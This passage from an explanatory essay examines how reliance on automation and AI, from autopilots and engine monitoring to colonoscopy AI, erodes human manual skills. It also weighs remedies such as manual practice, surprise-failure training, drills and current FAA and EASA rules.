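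In medicine, Levartovsky and Kopylov worry that trainees will learn to look for the AI's markings rather than for polyps. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was on. The Kessel and Wickens experiments also give some reason for concern, since men who had only watched an autopilot gained little or no advantage when they later steered themselves. The less experienced Norwegian doctors had each done at least 100 colonoscopies before they used AI, so their results are weak evidence about people who learn with it from the start.

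### What a ship's engineer hears and smells

Ship engineers traditionally learn a good deal about an engine without looking at a gauge. They may hear a failing bearing, smell leaking fuel, or feel an unusual vibration through a handrail or the deck. This manual sensing still works when the monitoring system has lost its data.

To notice a fault by sound or smell, an engineer has to know what the engine is like when nothing is wrong. Engineers learn this by walking around the machinery every day, at different speeds and in different weather. On many modern ships, nobody stays in the engine room at night, and alarms wake an engineer if needed. Engineers who spend most of the day in a soundproofed control room also have fewer chances to learn. A simulator can reproduce sounds more easily than smells.

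The Finnish engine maker Wärtsilä says its Expert Insight service uses AI to spot unusual behaviour in equipment early enough to prevent failures. That may well be true, since a sensor can pick up changes too small for a person to feel. But Wärtsilä sells the service, and its claim is about ships whose sensors are working. There seems to be no published experiment on how well engineers detect faults by sound and smell, or how long they keep the ability.

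At a pilots' forum, Airbus test pilot Terry Lutz predicted that future crews would be able to use the autopilot in many degraded conditions (Rosenkrans, 2012, *Top-Level Automation*). If he is right, crews will need manual control less often, but someone will still have to work out which systems to trust.

### Ways to keep skills alive

Regular manual work is the most obvious remedy. The German studies support it for precise flying, since pilots with more recent practice flew better, but they don't show that extra practice would improve the others. What people practise also matters. Casner and colleagues think that flying by hand with the flight director probably does too little to maintain instrument reading, because the pilot only has to follow its commands. It does nothing for navigation, which needs practice without the map.

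Both letters about the Polish study recommend regular sessions with the AI off, but the doctors in the study were already doing 47% of their examinations without AI when their detection rate fell. If they did lose skill, frequent work without AI was not enough to prevent it. Hospitals could also measure detection with and without AI separately, as van de Sande and colleagues propose, so that doctors at least learn when their unaided work is getting worse.

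Simulator practice with surprise failures suits the thinking skills better, but only if the failures really are surprising. In Casner's experiment, the seven pilots who at least sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training did no better than the others. The researchers suspect that such training covers only a few familiar faults. In a 2018 experiment by Annemarie Landman and colleagues, ten pilots practised with unpredictable, varied problems and ten with predictable ones. The first group coped better with a new problem that took them by surprise. In Manzey's experiment, students who had met one wrong diagnosis from their aid were much less likely to accept another. These are small studies of short-term effects, and they don't show how often people need to repeat the training.

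Cutting the link in a drill tests equipment as well as people. It can reveal a missing compass, outdated paper forms or a wrong telephone list. London's controllers had practised their fallback procedures before September 2026, but it is unclear how much the practice helped, because there was no unpractised centre to compare them with. Controlled trials of such drills also seem to be lacking. Announced drills don't give crews practice in noticing a failure. For that, crews need false or ageing data, which is safer to provide in a simulator.

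Employers can also keep experienced staff on shift or on call, which helps most if those staff still do the manual work. The long-haul captains flew less precisely than the first officers despite having far more experience, and Casner's pilots had trouble with false airspeed even after thousands of hours of flying. Experienced staff may be more valuable as teachers while they still remember the manual method.

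### Current rules on manual practice

Airline rules are stricter about practice in simulators than on real flights. Since March 2019, American airlines have had to train pilots in simulators to fly departures and arrivals by hand and to cope with unreliable airspeed readings. For flights with passengers, the FAA's circular *Flightpath Management* (2022) only recommends that pilots fly by hand, at least periodically for the whole departure and arrival, and practise with different combinations of automation switched off.

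An earlier FAA safety alert advises against quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless they have scientific support. This advice is reasonable because nobody seems to have established how much practice is enough, but it leaves the amount to airlines and pilots. In Europe, EASA (2013) encouraged airlines to include manual flying in training and, where feasible, in normal flights, but decided that the problem did not justify a mandatory directive.

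European rules also generally require pilots to have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, which they can do in a simulator. The long-haul captains averaged 3.4 landings in 30 days, about three times the required rate, yet a quarter of them exceeded the licensing limits.

International standards require ships' deck officers to show, when they first qualify, that they can fix a position from landmarks and the stars. They can usually renew their certificates every five years based on their time at sea, even if they relied on satellite positioning throughout.

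### The cost of practising on real flights and patients

Practising manual skills in live operation exposes passengers and patients to people who are out of practice. EASA wants airlines to assess carefully when pilots may practise on commercial flights, and ACT ARC, a committee that advises the FAA on airline training, recommends formally assessing the risks. Hand flying takes a pilot's attention away from traffic, weather and the other pilot. Airlines can limit the risk by choosing good weather and quiet airspace, but pilots then get no practice in the conditions where they would most need manual skills.

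If a colonoscopy clinic switches its AI off for 100 of the 1,000 examinations it does each year, doctors may miss adenomas that they would have found with the AI. They would miss them in about three patients if AI raises detection by 2.9 percentage points, as it seemed to in the later months of the Polish study, and in about eight if it raises detection by 8.1 points, the average in a set of 20 randomised trials. Several studies of everyday practice have found no benefit from AI, and if that is true at the clinic, switching it off would not lead doctors to miss more adenomas.

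Suppose the AI breaks down for 1% of examinations, or ten a year, and practice restores the full 6 points the Polish doctors seemed to lose. Doctors would then find adenomas in 0.6 more patients a year during breakdowns (10 × 0.06). On these figures, practising on patients does more harm than good if breakdowns are the only reason for it. It would make more sense if it also made doctors better when the AI is on, because they still have to point the camera at the right places and notice what the AI misses. A clinic could avoid most of the harm by having doctors practise on recorded examinations instead, though they would then practise only spotting adenomas, not handling the camera.
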